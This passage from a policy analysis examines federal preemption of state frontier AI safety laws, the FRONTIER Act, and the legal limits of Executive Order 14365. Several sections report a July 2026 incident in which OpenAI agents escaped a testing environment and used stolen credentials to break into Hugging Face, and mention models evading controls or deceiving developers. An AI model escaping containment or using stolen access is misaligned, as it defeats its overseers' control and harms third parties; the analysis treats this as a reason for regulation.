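| 24 September 2026 | 26 attorneys general | For federal safety rules, no preemption and state enforcement | Illinois Attorney General's Office |

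Attorneys general support state authority more broadly than they support frontier safety measures. Those of Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Ohio, South Carolina, Tennessee and Utah signed the November 2025 letter opposing a federal ban on state AI laws. None of the nine signed the September 2026 letter, which called for federal oversight of safety testing and international cooperation to pace AI development, and Oklahoma was the only solidly Republican state whose attorney general did. An official can oppose a federal ban without favoring any particular regulation.

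Counting signatures also misses some Republican opponents of preemption. Arkansas's attorney general did not sign the November 2025 letter but had praised Congress for dropping the moratorium, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*.

The signatories of the legislators' letter of June 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), include seven from Utah, seven from Ohio and ten from South Dakota. They worried mainly about copyright, discrimination, privacy and chatbots that harm children, and mentioned "new cyber risks" only in passing. Republican-led states have considered frontier transparency bills, but all three enacted frontier laws are in states with Democratic governors.

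### Federal inaction

States passed frontier AI laws while Congress passed none, so displacing those laws now could leave nothing in their place. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen makes this argument in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, noting that Congress has also failed to protect children online and consumers' data. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said in a release from the Office of Senator Chris Murphy that states "must not be penalized for acting in the public interest in the meantime".

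This is a strong argument against a moratorium with no federal duties attached, but it weakens once Congress offers its own duties. The legislators who signed the June letter overstated it when they wrote that the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". That is wrong for frontier safety. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, explains that the draft would require published safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits, partly in wording taken almost verbatim from SB 53. The complaint is stronger for other state laws on AI development. For example, the draft could suspend a rule against discriminatory model design, and Branch notes that the draft does not address algorithmic discrimination.

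### Several regulators in case one fails

A federal duty protects nobody if the responsible agency is underfunded, too close to the companies or led by someone who doubts the danger. Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI and wants a federal regime, concedes that this could happen. The draft act would put the Commerce Department in charge, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. If states keep their authority, a developer that persuades one regulator not to act still faces others. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" in a statement carried by ArcaMax.

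Congress could provide some of this protection without letting states write their own rules. The attorneys general asked in September for full authority to enforce federal protections, which would help if a federal agency did nothing about a violation. But if the agency weakened the rules, state officials would be enforcing the weaker version, and only separate state law guards against that.

State governments can also back down under pressure. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that threats to withhold federal broadband money led Virginia's lawmakers to hold back on AI bills. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on two lawsuits against it. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

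Illinois still enacted SB 315 in July. The strictest state's rule effectively applies nationwide, so the case for several regulators requires only one large state to hold out. Opponents dislike this arrangement because it lets one state set the rule for the whole country.

### Whether a state agency can judge a frontier model

Bullock doubts that states can understand frontier AI well enough to act as backup regulators. Illinois's act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency explicit power to define them for frontier AI. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so he expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. He also doubts that New York's financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

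California already has this problem. Bullock reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in cursory, general terms. The state has no realistic way to make xAI give as much detail as its competitors do.

Supporters can answer that officials enforcing the three acts only have to judge whether a developer met its duties and told the truth, not whether its model is safe. Prosecutors handle similar questions in fraud cases, with help from whistleblowers and outside experts. The attorneys general do not claim they can replace federal evaluators. They want model-safety experts to lead federal oversight of testing. In their September letter, quoted by ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026), they wrote that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters".

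This answer works much better for lies and missed deadlines than for a weak safety plan that a company follows faithfully. Still, limited state expertise is a reason to add a capable federal regulator, but a poor reason to stop states from enforcing the duties they can check.

### How quickly states can revise their rules

State attorneys general told the FCC that states often receive complaints first and have the "proximity and agility to identify emerging threats", according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. Utah, the usual example, passed the first state law aimed specifically at generative AI in 2024 and added rules for mental health chatbots in 2025. States have also moved quickly on frontier AI, with three enacting laws in little more than nine months.

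Complaints are less useful for detecting catastrophic risks. A parent may notice that a chatbot is encouraging self-harm, but no customer sees the theft of model weights or a model evading controls inside a laboratory. Even when a state legislates quickly, protection may come later. Illinois's audits, for example, do not start until 2028. Many state legislatures also sit for only part of the year.

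An incident in July 2026 shows why the rules will need revision. OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models. The three states require reports of lost control only after death or injury, so a similar break-in that hurt nobody might not be reportable unless the model had also deceived its developer. States could close this gap in their 2027 sessions. Whether they do will test the speed argument better than chatbot laws have.

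A federal ceiling would prevent that correction if Congress wrote the definition into the statute and was slow to amend it. The danger is smaller if a federal agency can update the details. The draft Great American AI Act would give the Commerce Department fairly broad rulemaking power, so the speed argument depends on whether the department would use that power.

### State laws as experiments

The state legislators and the House Democrats both call states "laboratories of democracy", meaning that one state tries a rule, others watch, and Congress adopts what works. Frontier AI law has followed part of this path, since other states and federal drafters have borrowed California's text.

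But copying a law does not show that it reduced risk. An ordinary state experiment mainly affects that state's residents, so other states can serve as a comparison. SB 53 changes what developers do for customers everywhere, which leaves no comparable group of frontier developers unaffected. California's advisers wanted this wider influence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a chance to "provide a blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders". Cooper and Razis, cited in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), like the idea of states as laboratories but consider a patchwork of state laws far from ideal for interstate issues.

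Congress can still learn from the state laws how particular requirements work in practice. Regulators will learn whether developers can file a useful report within 72 hours and whether auditors find anything that the company had not disclosed. xAI's thin framework already shows that a duty to publish does not guarantee useful content, and the draft federal act would let the Commerce Department set a "minimum quality" for such documents. If Congress suspended Illinois's law before the first audits, it would have to design federal audits without any results from the state's.

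### Who decides what is more protective

A federal minimum needs a test for which state laws exceed it. In November 2026, Representative Trahan proposed revising the FRONTIER Act to preempt weaker state laws and preserve more protective ones. According to Targeted News Service, she has released only a summary, with the bill text to follow, so the test is not yet settled.

A 72-hour reporting deadline is stricter than a 15-day one, but some rules are harder to compare. Suppose federal law required a confidential report to one agency within 24 hours, and a state required a public report within 15 days. The federal rule would alert the government sooner, while the state rule would warn other companies and the public. A court could reasonably call either one more protective.

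The outcome also depends on whether judges compare whole laws or single provisions. New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline but doesn't require audits. If Congress required audits and set a 15-day deadline, a judge comparing the laws as a whole might find New York's weaker and strike it all down, including the shorter deadline. The deadline would survive if the judge compared the laws provision by provision.

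Congress could leave these disputes to the courts, but the legislators who signed the June letter expect the technology industry to "weaponize" ambiguous preemption language in litigation. Congress could instead let a federal agency decide, but that would give an administration hostile to state laws a veto over them. The deference clauses in the three state acts, by contrast, let state officials decide whether a federal standard is equivalent.

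The attorneys general want to prohibit preemption altogether, and there is a good practical case for doing so. A weaker state rule does not lower the federal minimum, because developers must still obey the federal rule. Congress could therefore drop the "more protective" test and let states add any duty that a developer can perform while complying with federal law. Courts would only have to decide whether a company can obey both laws. Developers would face some duplicate filings, and state duties that add cost but little safety.

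## The case for giving up some state authority in exchange for federal safety duties

Some AI safety researchers and advocates would accept a federal law that displaces the state frontier acts, but only if it imposes duties at least as strong and preempts state law only on the subjects those duties cover. When Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, rejected the draft Great American AI Act in June 2026, he said in a statement that Roll Call carried, "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts."

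The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 21 July 2026, came much closer to those terms than the June draft. Many who might accept such a trade praised it, though most of the safety groups among them still wanted changes.

### What a trade could add

The state acts mainly require disclosure, and nobody outside a company decides whether its safety framework is good enough. The FRONTIER Act would give that job to private assessors licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain one of these assessors, called an independent verification organization, to judge whether their safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. King likes this design in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* because Congress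 would not have to write technical standards into law, and assessors could change their methods as models change.

The commerce secretary could also suspend the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the three state acts gives any official a comparable power.

Incident reporting would improve too. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, compared with only one in the state acts. A developer would have to report stolen model weights, or a loss of control like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, even if nobody was hurt. It would have 72 hours, the same as in New York and Illinois. A state would be exchanging its own reporting rule for a broader one, a trade that clearly favors safety.

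The value of the outside assessments is harder to judge. The bill treats a catastrophic risk as acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, so a very useful model could pass even if it is quite dangerous. The bill also leaves Commerce to write the rules on when developers must take corrective action, and lax rules would let a developer continue despite an unfavorable assessment. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants a firmer requirement. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* contends that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

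### Who endorsed the bill and who held back

Within a week of the bill's introduction, Rep. Lori Trahan's office published *What They’re Saying*, a collection of favorable comments. A sponsor's press release is not a fair sample of opinion, and some of the people quoted stopped well short of urging Congress to pass the bill as written. But Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he expected passing it to be difficult. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, thought it "actually worth going for" because outside evaluation would quickly build federal capacity and show how developers use models internally.

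Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft because it thought the preemption clause would stop states from adopting even light transparency rules. The group backed the bill after the sponsors narrowed the clause, according to *ICYMI* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

ARI did not endorse the FRONTIER Act. In June its president, Brad Carson, had called preempting state laws a "generational mistake", and the group had run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. By July he was "pleased" that the sponsors had addressed some concerns. Most of the objections in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* are to terms that the sponsors could revise.

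| Group or person | View of the July bill | Remaining request or objection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) | Strongest federal proposal to date | No displacement until federal replacements are ready; clearer audit provisions | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Charlie Bullock, Institute for Law & AI | Best AI safety bill yet | Some flaws, not specified | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
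| Encode AI | Meaningfully better than the June draft | "Important issues", not specified | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Secure AI Now | Strongest federal frontier bill to date | Imperfect, without details | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Right balance of oversight and restraint | None stated | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Public Knowledge | Best proposal so far | Main objection met by narrower preemption | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
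| ARI | Improved, but needs critical changes | Immediate displacement, loose wording, no expiry date, no whistleblower channel, release decisions left to developers | ARI |

Some Democrats had refused to bargain over preemption at all. A House Democratic commission on AI said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Its co-chair Valerie Foushee of North Carolina denounced every attempt to preempt the states, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026).

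### The conditions of a fair trade

States should lose authority only over subjects that the federal law regulates. The June draft went further and covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of a model. Roll Call reported that it would have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarking. The July bill covers only catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. ARI still worries that courts could stretch the wording to reach state laws that protect patients and consumers from unsafe AI. Anthropic's suggestion that preemption be "construed narrowly", with any ambiguity resolved in the states' favor, would help.

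Preempting state law only on the subjects the federal duties cover would also limit the harm from losing the whistleblower provisions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft would have protected employees who report dangers, but ARI found no reporting channel for them in the July bill. With preemption limited this way, California and Illinois should keep their own protections, but workers in most other states would get nothing new.

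AVERI and ARI both object to the timing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives large developers at least a year from enactment to publish a framework and hire a compliance auditor, but ARI says the bill would displace state law immediately. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, California's and New York's framework duties would lapse that day, and no federal duty would replace them until March 2028. Illinois's framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, so the gap there would be only two months. Outside assessors might not be available until much later, since ARI expects the market for them to take years to develop.

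Congress could close this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins. Supporters of a national rule would have to wait a little longer for it, which is a minor drawback if they intend the federal duties to work.

The sponsors have already accepted state enforcement. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

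They moved the other way on an expiry date. The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years, while the July bill has no time limit. ARI objects that this would permanently constrain the states. With an expiry date, companies that want a single rule would have to ask Congress for an extension, and legislators could demand stronger duties in return. Without one, the states and their allies would have to find the votes in Congress to end the displacement.

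### Whether the federal duties would last

Defenders of state authority have good reason to fear that the federal safety duties would not last as long as the ban on state rules. A later Congress could repeal the audit requirement and keep the ban. An administration could do much of the same damage without Congress by setting weak minimum requirements for safety frameworks or licensing lenient assessors.

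Under the July text, Commerce may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law, but it may not lower them. Suppose better training methods let a company build a dangerous model with half the computing power the law now specifies. Commerce could not extend the law to that company, and the bill's preemption clause might stop a state from regulating it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises this problem and predicts that the new Commerce office would be "unprepared" and "underpowered".

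An expiry date would limit the damage, but Congress could protect the states more directly by preempting their laws only while the federal duties remain in force. If Congress repealed an audit requirement, or a court struck it down, the states would regain the power to require audits. This clause would protect the states less if a federal agency left its rules in force but neglected them.

If state advocates refuse the trade, Congress can still displace state laws later without offering anything in return. The White House asked for roughly that in March 2026. With Democrats controlling both chambers from January 2027, such a bill has little chance for two years, so state advocates can hold out for better terms. But they have less reason to hold out past the next election, which could give their opponents the votes to preempt without a trade.

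### Whether the price is too high for developers

Opponents of regulation have nearly the opposite complaint. The three state acts cost the largest companies little, and the FRONTIER Act would leave in place state laws on chatbots, privacy and consumer protection. In exchange for this limited relief, the biggest developers would accept assessors who can inspect unredacted records at any time, and emergency orders backed by fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The bill would also create a federal rulemaking office, although the White House had asked Congress not to create one.

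The June draft offered industry broader preemption of state law than the July bill, but it still drew opposition from industry groups, the Washington Examiner reported. When the July bill appeared, TechNet agreed that the country needs a federal framework for evaluating national security risks, but pointed to the June draft as "a constructive starting point".

The bill would, however, also give developers a predictable procedure for emergency restrictions. Its emergency section would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and it includes a hearing, time limits and judicial review. After the government cut off foreign users from two Anthropic models in June, a large developer may value that predictability more than freedom from SB 53. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favors restrained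 regulation, calls the bill "light-touch" because it would regulate only a handful of frontier companies.

That argument will persuade companies that expect federal intervention anyway. Companies that don't expect it would do better to keep the state laws, at least while those laws stay this mild.

### How the sponsors' terms changed

Rep. Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption before he persuaded Trahan, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and she attributed her decision to the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Their June draft offered federal safety duties in return for three years without state laws on model development. On the Republican side, co-sponsor Houchin warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Obernolte's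 office.

Seven weeks later the sponsors had limited preemption to catastrophic risk and cut the incident-reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, but they had also removed the expiry date. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, sought to add duties to contain models after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 19 November Trahan went much further by proposing to preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

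The July changes came more than three months before the midterms, so the election cannot explain them. The sponsors credited feedback on the draft, and Public Knowledge's change of position suggests that critics got better terms by withholding support. The break-in probably also contributed to the changes. Trahan's November proposal came two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, when she had less need to offer Republicans a ceiling.

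Democrats also now have a proposal under which states would give up much less. The SAFE AI Act outline, released the same day, combines outside checks and emergency powers with a federal floor. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says it includes "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", civil penalties and incident reports. These are most of the benefits states would have gained in exchange for their authority under the July bill. If Congress can pass the SAFE AI Act, there is little reason left to make that trade.

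Democrats may not be able to pass a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules. Targeted News Service carried the November revision as a release from Trahan alone, describing "her" updated act, and a floor would give Obernolte's party little of the uniformity it wanted. President Trump could also veto the bill, and Democrats will not have the votes to override him by themselves. Their stronger position lets them demand a delay before federal law displaces state law, an expiry date, and thresholds that can be lowered as well as raised. But if they need Republican votes or the president's signature, they will probably have to offer some preemption in return.

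## Whether the executive branch can displace state law without Congress

Defenders of state laws can hold out for better terms in Congress only if the president cannot displace those laws on his own. President Trump tried to displace them with Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot void a state law, and by early December 2026 none of the order's tools had displaced any of the three frontier acts. The order has had more effect on bills that states had not yet passed.

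### Why an order cannot void a state law

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law, but not executive orders, which are instructions from the president to federal officials. Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order does not purport to preempt state AI laws. It directs agencies to take steps that could make preemption easier later, or make state laws more costly to keep.

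The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to follow an international court's ruling and reconsider the convictions of certain Mexican nationals. Texas refused because its procedural rules barred a new hearing. The Court sided with Texas. It held that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution to override those rules, and that he had it from neither.

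Presidents have somewhat more power to displace state law in foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court voted 5–4 to strike down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe in the Nazi era, because it interfered with agreements the president had made with Germany and other governments. The precedent is unfavorable for California because a president displaced a state disclosure law without a statute, and a future agreement with another country on AI might support a similar argument. But in *Medellín* the Court described such cases as a narrow group about settling claims with foreign governments and nationals, and Executive Order 14365 does not rely on a foreign agreement.

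The order therefore works through agencies. The table sets out its five main tools.

| Tool | Claimed authority | What a court would ask | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | Justice Department's power to sue | Does the Constitution or existing federal law already forbid the state law? | Set up in January 2026; all three frontier acts still stand |
| List of "onerous" state laws | Commerce Department's advisory role | Nothing directly, because the list has no legal force | Very probably unpublished |
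| Conditions on BEAD and other grants | The statutes that created each grant | Did Congress authorize the condition, and is it constitutional? | States still awaiting BEAD rules in the autumn |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) disclosure standard | None named | Did Congress give the FCC power over AI developers? | Deadline apparently not yet running |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | Federal ban on deceptive business practices | Does the state law force a company to deceive consumers? | Proposed on 1 July 2026; comments closed on 31 July |

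### The AI Litigation Task Force

The order directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. Attorney General Pam Bondi set it up on 9 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *March 2026* (2026). The Justice Department could already sue states, so the task force adds staff and attention but no new legal grounds. The task force may choose to challenge a state law because it conflicts with White House policy, but to win it must persuade a judge that the Constitution or existing federal law forbids that state law.

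The order suggests challenging state laws on the grounds that they unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, under the dormant commerce clause, or that existing federal regulations preempt them. The preemption argument is weak against the frontier acts because no federal regulation yet sets safety duties for frontier developers that a state duty could conflict with. Bullock adds that an affected company could bring such a case itself, and that in December 2025 he knew of none against the most prominent state AI laws. The lack of cases may suggest that such claims are weak, though a company might also decline to sue because compliance costs little or because a lawsuit against a safety law would look bad.

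The task force had filed no lawsuits by March 2026. JD Supra attributed this partly to the planned sequence, in which the Commerce Department would first identify laws for referral. But the order's official text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), does not require the task force to wait. The task force can challenge any conflicting law, "including, if appropriate," those that Commerce identifies. Later litigation over AI laws in Colorado and Minnesota did not test the frontier acts.

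### The list of "onerous" laws

The order gave Commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified the "onerous" ones. The evaluation had to cover at least laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The frontier acts regulate disclosure and do not prescribe outputs, so they would most likely fall into the second category. A leaked draft of the order had attacked SB 53 by name, but the signed version did not mention it. Bullock thought the omission lowered the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

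Accounts differ on whether Commerce ever published the list. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* reports that it was published on 11 March 2026 and that the laws named included Colorado's AI law and SB 53. Official documents suggest it was not published. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, issued a policy notice on 3 September that left it to "subsequent guidance" to settle who may use the remaining money for other purposes. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reported that this guidance would still have to specify which states' AI laws disqualified them. When the FTC announced its proposed statement in July, it criticized Colorado's law and cited the December order but no Commerce evaluation.

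Press reports from the spring are also consistent with this. NTIA's chief of staff said in February that the agency was trying to narrow the definition of "onerous", and guidance on it was still pending on 1 April, three weeks after the date the wiki gives for the list's publication. Commerce very probably had not published the list by September, so the wiki is very probably wrong.

The exclusion from BEAD money and the FCC's deadline both depend on a published list, though the list would not bind any court. Without one, legislators must guess which bills would cost their state money.

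### The FCC and the lesson of net neutrality

The order directs the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state laws. He must do so within 90 days of the Commerce list's publication. This is the tool most directly aimed at the frontier acts' disclosure duties, which a valid FCC regulation could displace much as a federal statute would.

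An agency can preempt state law only with power that Congress has given it, and the order names no such power. The Communications Act lets the FCC regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Bullock reports that the FCC had never claimed significant authority over AI development. He quotes Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption but called stretching the Communications Act this far "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

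Recent Supreme Court decisions make it harder for an agency to displace state law by reading an existing statute broadly. Since 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute just because it is reasonable. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political significance.

The FCC has already lost a similar dispute in which it had a stronger position. Net neutrality rules bar internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic and from selling priority to some websites. In 2015 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service, which gave it strong powers over providers, and used those powers to adopt national rules. In December 2017, under new leadership, it reclassified broadband as an "information service", repealed most of the rules and barred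 states from adopting their own. California passed a net neutrality law anyway. The governor signed it on 30 September 2018, and the Justice Department sued the same day.

In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., largely upheld the repeal but struck down the ban on state rules. The FCC could not base the ban on its powers over telecommunications services, because it had just decided that broadband was not a telecommunications service. Its remaining powers over information services were too limited to support the ban, and a federal policy favoring deregulation gave it no authority. The court held that where the commission lacks authority to regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law". The judges left open whether a particular state rule might conflict with a valid federal one.

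Trade groups for internet providers, including ACA Connects, then argued that California's law created such a conflict by defeating the FCC's deliberate choice of light regulation. The Justice Department dropped its own lawsuit in February 2021, after President Biden took office, but the trade groups continued. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to block the law. An agency that has power over a subject can sometimes preempt state rules by deciding that the subject should go unregulated. The FCC could not, because it had given up the power to impose such rules when it reclassified broadband. The court also rejected the argument that federal law occupied the whole field, because the Communications Act leaves a role for the states.

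The FCC tried to restore national net neutrality rules in 2024. Another appeals court struck them down in January 2025, holding that the statute itself makes broadband an information service. The ruling strengthened the states' position, because any later commission would find it harder to claim the authority to displace state net neutrality rules.

If the FCC simply declared that state AI disclosure laws conflict with a light-touch national policy, it would repeat the argument it lost in *Mozilla*. The executive order contemplates a federal disclosure standard with its own requirements, which would avoid the objection that the agency was offering only an absence of rules. But the FCC would still need the power to impose that standard on AI developers. It would also have to claim broad authority over the companies the White House wants to free from regulation, and a later commission could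 use that authority to regulate them strictly. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the net neutrality question, so the two appeals court decisions are strong precedents but do not settle it.

### The FTC's theory of deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act, the federal consumer protection statute, forbids deceptive business practices. The FTC undoubtedly has power to enforce it against AI companies, which gives the agency a stronger basis for displacing state law than the FCC has. Its argument still depends on whether a state AI law ever requires deception.

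The commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on its proposed statement. Its theory, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains, is that AI companies tell consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim at accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers answers toward some other goal may mislead them. If a state law required such steering, the company could not comply without deceiving consumers, and the federal ban on deception would prevail.

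The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law, including the version that replaced the original in May 2026. The commission thinks a developer liable for discriminatory results might distort its model's answers to avoid that liability. But under federal deception law, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive only if it would mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. A company that clearly explains how it adjusts its model may not mislead anyone. The FTC accepts that truthful disclosure can avoid liability, though it would not count a disclosure "buried in terms of service". If a company can obey Colorado's law and be honest about how it does so, it can comply with both laws.

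The FTC could still argue that state pressure to adjust outputs obstructs the purpose of the federal ban on deception, even where it is possible to comply with both. Arnold & Porter expects states to contest this. Bullock also found no instance of the FTC using that ban to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. He thought states would probably win, partly because the original Colorado law prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful.

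The theory hardly applies to frontier safety laws. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 do not tell developers what answers their models must give. They make deception less likely, because they forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. A developer might train a model to refuse questions about making a pathogen as part of its framework, and some users would not get the answer they wanted. But the developer chooses that safeguard itself, and the published framework describes it.

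A policy statement, even a final one, explains how an agency reads the law and generally cannot preempt anything. It would matter mainly as an argument in a later case. The digital rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced and that the proposal would have it judge which AI outputs are accurate.

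### Using broadband money as leverage

Congress created BEAD in 2021 to bring high-speed internet to places without it. The Trump administration cut the cost of the states' construction plans, partly by dropping a preference for fiber, which left about $21 billion of the $42.45 billion. The order directs NTIA to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment funds" (money for purposes other than building networks) "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Under a separate provision, every agency is to consider limiting discretionary grants to states that don't enact such laws, or that make a binding promise not to enforce them while the grant lasts.

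Congress may attach conditions to federal money that it could not impose as direct commands. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. Such conditions must promote the general welfare, give states clear notice, relate to the program's purpose and comply with the rest of the Constitution. They also can't be so severe that they amount to compulsion. An agency must also have authorization from Congress to add a condition.

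*The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026) applies these rules to the broadband money. McGrail works for an AI safety advocacy group, so he is not a neutral party, but his argument stays close to the statute.

The administration's case is weakest on clear notice. States must be able to tell from the statute, or from rules it clearly authorizes, what they are agreeing to. The BEAD statute never mentions AI. It requires NTIA to divide the money by a formula based on how many places lack service, and to check that a state's proposed spending is in "the public interest" and serves the act's purposes. If a state fails to use its share, NTIA must redistribute the money under the same formula, so an AI condition would let the agency override a division that Congress set.

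On relatedness, the administration argues that AI applications need fast networks, so state laws that hold back AI reduce the value of the networks BEAD pays for. This connection is thin, since a rule requiring OpenAI to publish a safety plan does not make it harder to lay cable in rural Louisiana. McGrail observes that the same reasoning would let NTIA punish states for strict cryptocurrency laws, since cryptocurrency also runs on the internet. He considers relatedness a closer question than coercion but doubts that it would decide a case, because a judge who accepted the link between AI and broadband when reading the statute would probably accept it here too.

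Coercion is the weakest of the three objections on these facts, though it is the one politicians raise most readily. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, called the order "illegal federal coercion, plain and simple", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025). In 2012, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had unconstitutionally coerced states by threatening those that declined to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, with losing money worth more than 10 percent of their budgets. West Virginia, one of the most exposed states, stood to lose a one-time sum of roughly $570 million in BEAD money, about 2.8 percent of a $20.4 billion budget. The coercion argument would be stronger if many agencies threatened to withhold grants at the same time. Bullock estimates that the federal government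 gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it in discretionary grants.

States have one encouraging precedent. In November 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled against the Transportation Department's attempt to make its grants depend on cooperation with immigration enforcement. The judge found that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on spending.

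The BEAD statute makes a similar victory harder. It exempts NTIA's decisions from the federal law that lets courts set aside arbitrary agency action. It also sends challenges to a single court in Washington, which must uphold the agency unless it finds corruption, fraud or comparable misconduct. States would answer that these limits don't cover a decision the statute never authorized, or that they cannot block constitutional claims. The states should probably win if a court reaches the question of authority, but it is much less certain that a court will reach it.

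NTIA has avoided the test so far. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that NTIA's administrator, Arielle Roth, told a House panel in June 2026 that guidance on the remaining money would come "this summer". *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that the September notice opened only a new round of network construction, and that a bipartisan group of senators was still pressing for the rest of the money on 30 September. In early November states received lists of places that might qualify for the construction round, which should take about nine months. The order's AI exclusion covers money for other uses, so its terms do not keep a state out of that round.

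### Net neutrality again, this time by contract

Meanwhile, the administration has used BEAD to get states to accept some of what the FCC could not impose on them. Condition 50 of the grant terms bars a participating state from enforcing net neutrality rules or broadband price regulation against providers that receive BEAD money. Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* quotes the NTIA head as saying the exemption must cover a provider's whole service area in the state. NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees Protect Your Rights* (2026) tells providers that the condition "creates an enforceable contractual right".

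In the autumn of 2026, California had to decide whether to accept its $1.42 billion. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reported that accepting would mean giving up enforcement for 14 years, even of laws the state had not yet passed. Consumer advocates urged the state to refuse. California took the money on 3 November but wrote to the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law. Two days later, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the administration gave the letter little weight.

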